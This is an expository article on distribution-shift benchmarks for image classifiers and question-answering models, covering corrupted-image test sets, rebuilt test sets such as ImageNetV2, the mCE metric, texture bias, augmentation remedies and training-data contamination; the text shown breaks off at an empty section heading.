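# Distribution-shift benchmarks for image and question-answering models, and the failures they expose

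## What a shifted test set measures

A distribution-shift benchmark is a test set whose examples differ in a chosen way from those a model was trained on. Researchers use such benchmarks to test whether an image classifier that recognises objects in clean photographs still recognises them in fog, in a drawing or from an odd angle, and whether a system that answers questions about encyclopedia articles can also answer questions about product reviews. Most of the best-known benchmarks for images and question answering are based on the older datasets CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SQuAD.

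### The ordinary test and its limits

Researchers usually gather one pool of labelled examples, split it at random, train a model on the larger part and score it on the rest, the held-out test set. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal account of how reliable that score is. The test set S is a random sample from a distribution D, L(S) is the model's average loss on S, and L(D) is its average loss over all of D. If nobody used S to build or choose the model, L(S) is close to L(D), and the margin of error shrinks as the sample grows. On one of the paper's own test sets, with 7,938 questions, the margin was about 0.6 points either way on a 100-point scale.

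So the held-out score is a good estimate of performance on new examples from the same source. It becomes less trustworthy when researchers spend years picking models by their scores on one test set, a problem known as adaptive overfitting. And it is an estimate for D only. If a second test set S′ comes from another distribution D′, the change in loss has three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′))

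The middle bracket is the effect of moving from one distribution to the other, which is what a shifted test set is meant to measure. The other two brackets are adaptive overfitting on the old test set and sampling noise in the new one. Both have to be small before anyone can attribute a drop in the score to the shift.

### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y differs between training, p(x, y), and testing, q(x, y). The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

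In covariate shift, the inputs change from p(x) to q(x), while the relation p(y | x) between input and label stays the same. A dog in fog is an unusual picture, but the right label is still "dog". In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, while the examples within each label look the same. For example, a species that was rare in the training photographs may appear in a third of the pictures from a new forest. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of the question "Which team does Messi play for?" A model trained before 2023 may well answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the right answer has since become Inter Miami.

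Concept shift makes it difficult to speak of robustness in general. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme example of a two-class task in which the labels swap places. No model can do well on both the old task and the new one without some indication of which one it is being tested on. Benchmark builders therefore mostly choose shifts that don't change the correct answer. Real changes of setting rarely involve only one kind of shift. A new hospital, for example, may have both different scanners and a different share of sick patients. Such cases are usually classified by groups of data, as domain generalization, where the test domains are absent from training, or subpopulation shift, where known groups appear in new proportions.

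In-distribution (ID) data come from the reference distribution, which is usually the training set's distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from the shifted distribution.

### The source datasets and their scores

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of which are closely related, such as breeds of dog. Researchers test on its 50,000 validation images because the organisers withheld the labels of the official test set. The score on both datasets is accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is the correct class.

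SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a reading test in which a model gets a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the stretch of text that answers the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (*SQuAD*, 2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the paragraph, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. Other workers supplied at least two more answers for each development and test question.

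The two scores in use are exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer matches one of the human answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the human answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Both of the model's words occur in the human answer, so precision is 1. They cover two of its four words after "the" is removed, so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If a second worker had highlighted "the monsoon trough", the model would get full marks on both scores, because only the best match counts.

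Rajpurkar and colleagues found that people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 when measured against each other's answers, and that most of the mismatches were harmless differences in detail. Exact match therefore partly measures how much detail an annotator likes to include.

### Three ways to build a shifted test set

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which are made by modifying existing images, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images. Most later work follows this distinction.

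The easiest way to build a shifted test set is to alter existing examples. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C consist of the original test images with noise, blur, simulated weather or compression added by an algorithm. Each image keeps its original label, and the builder controls the severity of each corruption, so a researcher can measure how accuracy falls as the corruption gets stronger. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) use the same method with more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) value such datasets for controlled experiments but argue that they do not generally reflect the shifts a model encounters in use.

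A second method is to repeat the original collection process and use the new examples it produces. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 were made this way. Miller and colleagues did the same for SQuAD, using the original generation code where they could get it, the same worker interface and instructions, and the same hourly pay adjusted for inflation. They built new test sets from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, known together as SQuAD-Shifts. The new Wikipedia set is a control. If models score about the same on it as on the old test set, repeating the procedure has had little effect on scores, and a larger drop on Amazon reviews must come from the text. Testing a SQuAD model on some other question-answering dataset can't isolate the effect of the text, because the workers, the interface and the style of question also change. Even human scores differ by 10 F1 points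 between SQuAD and NewsQA, a similar dataset built from news stories.

The remaining method is to collect test data from other domains. WILDS assembles ten datasets whose examples are tagged by hospital, camera, region, user or similar group, so that its builders can hold out whole groups for testing. ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R keep some or all of ImageNet's classes but change the kind of picture. ImageNet-A's photographs are unmodified, but unusually among these benchmarks, its builders kept only those that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified, so a low score partly reflects that filter.

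| Benchmark | Year | Construction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 2019 | Algorithmic corruption of CIFAR-10 test images | 10,000 images × 15 corruptions × 5 strengths |
| ImageNet-C | 2019 | Algorithmic corruption of ImageNet validation images | 50,000 images × 15 corruptions × 5 strengths |
| LAION-C | 2025 | Six artificial distortions of ImageNet images, 16 broad classes | about 131,000 images |
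| CIFAR-10.1 | 2018 | Repeated collection | about 2,000 images |
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | Repeated collection | three versions of 10,000 images |
| SQuAD-Shifts | 2020 | Repeated collection on four text sources | 37,691 questions |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | New photographs with varied viewpoints and backgrounds | 50,000 images, 113 classes shared with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Drawings from web search | about 50,000 images, 1,000 classes |
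| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 7,500 images, 200 classes |
| WILDS | 2020 | Ten application datasets split by domain | 6,515 to 539,502 examples per dataset |

When a shifted set has fewer classes than ImageNet, the comparison has to use only ImageNet test images from the same classes, as Taori and colleagues do for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Otherwise, the effect of having easier or harder classes would look like an effect of the shift.

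### How a foundation model takes the test

The design assumes a model with one known training set. A classifier learns from ImageNet's training images, and the researcher scores it on ImageNet's validation images and on the shifted set. A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, so the researcher must first turn it into a classifier or a question-answerer, which can be done in several ways.

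Zero-shot testing evaluates a model on a task without first giving it labelled examples of that task. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. To test it on ImageNet, the tester writes a caption for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and uses the text encoder to turn each caption into a vector. The image encoder turns each image into a vector too, and CLIP predicts the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector.

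For a linear probe, the tester runs ImageNet's training images through the frozen image encoder and fits a linear classifier to the resulting features. Fine-tuning also continues training the encoder's weights on those images. Language models allow a fourth option, in-context learning, in which the tester puts a few solved examples into the prompt and changes no weights. The examples can then come from a different distribution than the question that follows, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models which take both images and text are vulnerable to this kind of shift. Scoring also needs care, because a chatbot that answers a SQuAD question correctly in a full sentence gets an exact match of 0.

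The same pretrained weights can produce quite different in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores depending on the procedure used, so the scores mean little without a description of that procedure.

"In-distribution" (ID) has a clear meaning for a network trained on ImageNet, but it is harder to define for models trained on images from the web. Zero-shot CLIP never trained on ImageNet as such, and papers call ImageNet its ID test set by convention, regardless of its training data. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures much like those in ImageNet-C. They also measured the distance between image collections in a model's feature space; LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their own LAION-C. Much of ImageNet-C is therefore hardly a shift for a model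 trained on LAION.

Drawings raise the same difficulty. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings. Under a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the images in a de-duplicated version of LAION were renditions (about 16 million images), compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. They distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where the training data contain other images in the same style. Removing near-copies does not eliminate domain contamination. At least 6.4% of images were still renditions in a version of LAION from which researchers had already pruned the images most similar to the test sets.

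How much this matters depends on the test set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, compared how closely test images resemble their nearest neighbours in LAION-400M and in ImageNet's training set. The two similarities did not differ significantly for ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, so the objection that the model trained on similar images is weaker for those sets than for sketches. But even on those sets, the LAION-trained model was more accurate on images with a close neighbour in its training data.

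All these checks require access to the training data. Outsiders have no such access for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, commercial models that Li and colleagues also tested. The most a benchmark builder can do is use distortions so artificial that the web is unlikely to contain them. A small gap between ID and OOD scores could then mean either that the model generalises well or that it trained on plenty of similar material. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to classify blurry photographs, but it matters for predicting what happens under a shift nobody has tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

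### When a drop counts against the model

A fall in accuracy is evidence of a weakness in the model only if the shifted examples have correct labels and people can still do the task. Otherwise the fall may come from annotation errors or from inputs that no longer contain the answer. Taori and colleagues use only natural test sets whose labels people have thoroughly reviewed, and they cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 about equally well. A critic found possible label problems in ObjectNet, though a substantial drop remained after he allowed for them.

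Miller and colleagues ran both checks on SQuAD-Shifts. The graduate students and postdocs among them practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each test set. Their F1 was at most 3.0 points lower on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets than on the original set, while the models' scores fell much more on Reddit and Amazon. Filtering out malformed questions and wrong answers by hand changed the models' average score on the Amazon set by only 0.09 points.

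Artificially distorted images most need to be tested on people, because an algorithm can easily make the object unrecognizable. To show that LAION-C was solvable, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the information was still in the pictures. People may not be able to use that information, since the tuned model probably relied on cues that people do not, so the researchers also tested 19 people in a laboratory, over 11,400 trials. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and uneven lighting. The designers had tuned the strongest settings until either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing, so a person would not necessarily have avoided the errors a model makes at those settings.

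*OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that take both images and text, illustrates why accuracy alone cannot show what a shifted test set measures. One open-source model scored 34.56% on the benchmark's OOD-H portion, where guessing would give 50%. A model that merely lacked the relevant knowledge should score near 50%. The much lower score suggests that either the images contain cues that mislead the model or some of the labels are wrong, and only having people answer the same questions could show which.

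Accuracy drops are hard to compare between models with different in-distribution accuracies, even when each drop is measured fairly. Later work therefore reports effective robustness, which is a model's out-of-distribution accuracy beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

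## Corrupted images: CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C to measure how accurately image classifiers label pictures with ordinary damage. Much of the research on robustness at the time concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly in whatever way best fools a particular model. Adversarial robustness is a model's accuracy under the worst alteration of a given size, whereas the corruption robustness measured by these benchmarks is its average accuracy over a set of alterations that is the same for every model.

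### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

The corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group contains Gaussian noise, which appears in low-light photographs; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks. The blur group imitates a lens out of focus, a frosted window, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness, and the digital group contains changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

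Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severity levels, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 versions of every validation image. The effect also varies between images where possible; for example, each image gets a different fog pattern. The published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A researcher who generates the corruptions in memory is therefore running a slightly different test.

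Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do to state it clearly. Earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it robust to other blurs, so a good score after such training would overstate how well the model handles unseen corruptions. Researchers may still train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with standard cropping and mirroring. For tuning, the benchmark includes one extra corruption per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

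CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10's test images. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, consists of short sequences in which an image changes gradually, and it measures how often a model's prediction flips between frames.

### How mCE works

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. To put the corruptions on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error by AlexNet's. Let E(c) be the model's error rate on corruption c, averaged over the five severities, and A(c) the same figure for AlexNet. The corruption error is

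CE(c) = 100 × E(c) / A(c)

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

A model can get a low mCE simply by being good at ImageNet in the first place. The relative version therefore subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing:

relative CE(c) = 100 × (E(c) − E(clean)) / (A(c) − A(clean))

ResNet-50, a 2015 network that became the usual reference model, has a clean error of 23.9%. Its corruption errors are 80, 82 and 83 on the three noises; 75, 89, 78 and 80 on the blurs; 78, 75, 66 and 57 on the weather group; and 71, 85, 77 and 77 on the digital group. These average about 76.9, and the paper gives an mCE of 76.7, presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

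ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 measures its error relative to AlexNet's, not the percentage of images it gets wrong. AlexNet's error on Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so a corruption error of 80 corresponds to an error rate of about 71%. On brightness, the corruption error of 57 corresponds to about 32%. Converting all 15 values this way gives an average error of about 61%, so ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76% on clean images to about 39% on corrupted ones.

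On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's error rises by 70.9 − 23.9 = 47.0 points and AlexNet's by 88.6 − 43.5 = 45.1. The ratio is 1.04, so the relative corruption error is 104. The average over all 15 corruption types is 105.0, so ResNet-50 loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
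| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy. The exceptions are DenseNet and ResNeXt (the last two rows of the table), which combine features from many layers or parallel branches. Both lost less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet, and their larger versions did better than their smaller ones.

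The conclusion also depends on measuring robustness by subtraction. Relative mCE counts every lost point of accuracy the same, although a model with higher clean accuracy has more points to lose. AlexNet classifies about 21% of corrupted images correctly, which is 37% of its clean accuracy of 56.5%, while ResNet-50 keeps about half of its clean accuracy.

On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually report the error rate averaged over all corruptions and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's. Some compute an mCE with a different baseline network, and these values are not comparable with those for ImageNet-C.

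### Texture in place of shape

People can usually recognise an object through moderate noise or fog because its outline survives. The networks' errors suggest that they depend on fine pixel detail, which people largely ignore. The failure of one of Hendrycks and Dietterich's remedies also suggests this. When they ran a denoising filter over the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute the rise to the filter also removing subtle details from images that had no noise.

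Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this more directly. They began with silhouettes and line drawings, on which convolutional networks (CNNs, the standard image classifiers of the time) did much worse than people. But line drawings look very different from the training photographs, which alone might explain the failures. The researchers therefore made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface texture of another, and chose only objects and textures that all four test networks had classified correctly in the original images.

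Ten people saw pictures for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 categories for each picture. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer. Among the responses that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Responses that matched neither were fairly common because many of the generated pictures were hard to recognise.

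Training on ImageNet seems to encourage reliance on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the shape of most objects. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's validation images. They then built Stylized-ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the texture of every training image with that of a randomly chosen painting. The small-patch network's top-five accuracy on this dataset was only 10.0%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79.0%, and its reliance on shape in the cat-and-elephant test rose from 22% to 81%. The ResNet-50 architecture can therefore learn to use shape when texture is uninformative.

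Training ResNet-50 on ordinary and stylized images together lowered its mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3, although the training data contained none of the test corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to shape-based features, but the experiment does not isolate their effect, because stylized training images also vary widely in colour and brushstroke. A network trained only on stylized images was more sensitive to blur than one trained on ordinary images, possibly because paintings have many sharp edges.

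### Fine and coarse patterns

A second line of research describes the same weakness in terms of spatial frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of brightness. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or film grain. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with most frequencies removed. With only high frequencies left, the pictures looked almost blank to people, yet the networks classified over 50% of them correctly. Accuracy was still above 30% when only the lowest frequencies remained and the pictures were blobs of colour.

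A network can learn from patterns that people can hardly see, and a corruption that disturbs those patterns will reduce its accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies matter by adding a single wave of fixed strength to the test images, one frequency at a time, and measuring the error. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding certain strong waves to ImageNet images reduced accuracy to below 10%, although people could still tell what the images showed.

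They then compared ways of training on CIFAR-10. Gaussian augmentation adds random noise to the training images, and adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of transformations such as rotations and colour changes. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes because these occur in the test. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for mCE, which here uses the normally trained network as its baseline.

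| Training | Clean | Corrupted average | mCE | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96 | 77 | 100 | 68 | 90 | 82 |
| Gaussian noise | 94 | 83 | 98 | 92 | 72 | 57 |
| Adversarial | 87 | 81 | 108 | 83 | 73 | 77 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 86 | 64 | 78 | 95 | 95 |

Noise has proportionally more high-frequency content than natural images do, while fog and contrast changes mainly affect low frequencies. A network trained with noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse patterns, which fog disturbs. Its accuracy can therefore rise on noisy images and fall on foggy ones. An average over the 15 corruptions can hide this, so the separate scores are worth reading.

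The two summary scores can rank networks differently. Adversarial training raises average accuracy from 77% to 81% but makes mCE worse. The normal network makes few errors on fog, so a given increase in errors there raises the ratio a lot, while the same increase on a hard corruption hardly changes it. Yin and colleagues' set of 15 corruptions also replaces the standard set's Gaussian noise and frost with speckle noise and Gaussian blur.

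The Fourier account is more reliable for noise and blur than for weather. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the account implies that it should have risen. They suggest that low frequencies carry so much of the content of natural images that a network can't learn to ignore them as easily as it ignores high ones.

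### Two remedies

AutoAugment's results suggested that variety in training matters more than practice on any one kind of damage. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built a simpler method on that idea. AugMix makes each altered training image as follows:

1. It draws three chains of operations, each with one to three random steps, such as a rotation followed by a reduction in the number of colour levels.
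2. It applies each chain to the original image and blends the three results using random weights.
3. It blends the mixture with the original image, again with a random weight.

The last step keeps the picture recognisable, since long chains of operations can distort an image beyond use. AugMix makes two such versions of every image and adds a term to the training loss. If p is the network's predicted class probabilities for the original, and p₁ and p₂ are its predictions for the two altered versions, the loss is

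L(p, y) + λ · JS(p; p₁; p₂)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the correct label y. The second, weighted by λ, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions are identical and grows as they differ. This trains the network to give the same answer for all three versions.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. Averaged over four network designs, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5% with AugMix. The next-best method tested, which trains on blends of two different images, reached 23.5%. AugMix's improvement held for each corruption and severity but was less even across frequencies. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) maps the errors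 of an AugMix-trained network for each wave and shows gains in some high- and mid-frequency regions. Adding waves to the training images made the network much less sensitive at all frequencies.

The other remedy keeps the trained weights fixed. Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Each layer computes these two statistics from the current batch of images during training, but afterward it normally uses values stored from the training set. Fog or noise changes the signals, so the stored values no longer match them and later layers receive inputs on a different scale than in training.

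The solution is to recompute the batch normalization statistics from the corrupted images, which requires no labels. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) combines the new statistics with those from training, which serve as a prior so that a small batch of test images does not produce erratic estimates. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also found that robustness improved significantly without retraining. Part of the lost accuracy therefore comes from a mismatch of scale inside the network, and the learned features are still usable.

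However, adapting a model this way changes what the test measures, because the model processes a batch of corrupted images before making predictions, whereas the standard protocol gives it no information about the corruption. The two kinds of score therefore shouldn't be ranked together. Adaptation also assumes that the images in a batch have similar corruption, which is true of the benchmark's files but may not be true of photographs from many different cameras.

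### When augmentation resembles the test

AugMix follows the rule against training on the test corruptions, at least by name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different single transformations, overlaid as in AugMix, and tested them on motion blur, which none had seen in training. Networks trained with geometric operations such as shifts did much better than a network trained on clean images, probably because several shifted copies of a picture look blurred when overlaid. Those trained with colour operations did no better than the network trained on clean images.

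To measure such resemblances, they needed a distance between an augmentation and a corruption. They took a network trained without special augmentation and recorded how much a transformation changes the features in its last hidden layer, averaged over a sample of images. Call this average change f(t) for a transformation t. The minimal sample distance is then

d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c) over the corruption's samples‖

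Minimal sample distance is the distance from the average corruption to the closest augmentation in a large sample. It uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples to handle a corruption. When the training images were a mix of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the images contained that noise.

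Mintun and colleagues then trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of the nine operations common in AugMix-style training. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training images to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks generally made fewer errors on corruptions that were closer to their training images. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between images that the features represent it badly. Some similarities between operations and corruptions are not obvious from their names. Solarizing a picture, for example, inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does.

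An earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues fits this account. They trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions but one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose on 12 of the 13 types they could test, and on shot noise it went from 68% to 93%. The gain on shot noise is not surprising, because the training data still included two similar corruptions, speckle noise and impulse noise.

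The practical question is whether the gains survive on corruptions that resemble nothing in training. Mintun and colleagues generated a larger pool of natural-looking corruptions and selected ten that were far from the original 15 by their distance measure. The resulting sets are CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on them than on the original benchmarks, although some still beat the baseline. So part of what AugMix and similar methods had gained was general, and part came from a resemblance that the rule on training data had missed. (Taori and colleagues raise a wider doubt: in their experiments, robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones.)

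### LAION-C and models trained on the web

Web image collections such as LAION-400M already contain pictures much like those in ImageNet-C, so models trained on them see similar images even without augmentation. Li and colleagues compared models on ImageNet-C and their own benchmark, LAION-C, using the same 16 broad classes. Scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. Among nine models pretrained on a larger version of LAION, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other common out-of-distribution test sets.

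LAION-C has six distortions, each at five strengths. Besides the mosaics and stickers, one "glitches" the image by shifting rectangular regions sideways and misaligning the colour channels. Another redraws the image as short vertical lines, and another covers it with 150 to 1,000 geometric shapes. The last divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and makes the cells alternately lighter and darker. These distortions destroy local texture, hide part of the object or change the lighting.

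In the laboratory, people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they could not get used to the ones in the test. Each person saw two of the six distortions, so the "best person" in the table is a composite of different people. The scores are accuracies averaged over the five strengths and rounded to whole percentages.

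| | Average | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67 | 49 | 54 | 71 | 97 | 81 | 53 |
| EVA02-L | 67 | 54 | 58 | 78 | 94 | 76 | 41 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on LAION | 57 | 45 | 51 | 70 | 88 | 64 | 25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 20 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 43 | 45 | 65 | 80 | 54 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 84 | 61 | 38 |
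| Best person | 55 | 58 | 55 | 79 | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| Average person | 47 | 51 | 44 | 71 | 53 | 34 | 29 |

The two EVA models are large vision transformers trained first to fill in hidden parts of images and then on labelled ImageNet data. Their accuracy on clean ImageNet images is about 90%, against 81.2% for this ResNet-50, and this nine-point gap grows to more than 45 points on LAION-C. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 models that now have newer successors, were tested on a sample of 48,000 images and scored above the average person but below the best one.

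The scores on geometric shapes and stickers are less certain than the others because the paper's results for the ViT-H model are inconsistent. Its main results list 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but its results at each strength average about 12% for shapes and about 45% for stickers. The two sets of results agree for the other four distortions. The overall ranking may well stay the same if the scores are corrected.

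The strongest distortion settings also differ in how much of the image they leave recognisable. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H model on the distortions, its accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on the hardest vertical lines, but only from 14.7% to 47.7% on the hardest mosaics. A low score on those mosaics may partly reflect information missing from the images.

Li and colleagues see the results as a reversal, because only a few years earlier people had far outperformed the best models on distorted images. But a model can score higher without recognising the object better. At the strongest setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers think that some models then classify the picture by what remains of the background. When GPT-4o misclassified pictures with stickers, by contrast, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the object beneath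 them.

They also checked whether models and people fail on the same images. Let p be the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and q the share expected by chance from their accuracies alone. Error consistency is

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

A score of 1 means that a model and humans fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance predicts. No model scored above about 0.45, which was similar to the range earlier work had found for older, less accurate models. The newer models were much more accurate on distorted images, but their mistakes were not noticeably more human-like.

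## Rebuilt test sets: CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2

For almost a decade, researchers scored new image classifiers on the same test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the high scores would hold on new images collected by the same method. They built two new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, and tried to change as little as possible from the originals, unlike ImageNet-C, whose images are deliberately corrupted. Every model they tested still did worse on the new images, and researchers have since disagreed about how much of the drop is a fault in the models.

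### Repeating the recipe

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that its builders found by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Students then picked out good examples of each class. Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their search terms and found that 250 terms, 25 per class, covered more than 95% of the dataset. The mix of terms matters because some classes have odd contents. For example, the most common search term in the aeroplane class is "stealth bomber".

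One author then took the role of the students and chose new pictures for each search word. A second took the role of the original researchers and removed pictures that were unclear or broke the labelling rules. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search words and leaving out near-copies of CIFAR-10 images.

ImageNet's validation photographs come almost entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so Recht and colleagues searched Flickr again. They took photographs from the year after ImageNet's final 2012 release, and from a second year for classes that were short of images. They avoided the original period because ImageNet might have used up its good pictures and near-copies would have been hard to detect. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking may rely on a model trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145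 candidates.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and clicked on those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Every grid also contained some of ImageNet's original validation images, so the same workers judged both the old and new images.

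Selection frequencies vary widely between classes. Workers nearly always recognised African elephants, but they often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore sorted the original images of each class into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new images per class in the same proportions, for a total of 10,000. They then checked every image themselves and replaced those that were wrong or atypical. At one point, about half of the new "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, which are rarer in the original set. The team ran no classifiers on the new images until both test sets were complete.

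### Separating overfitting from a shift

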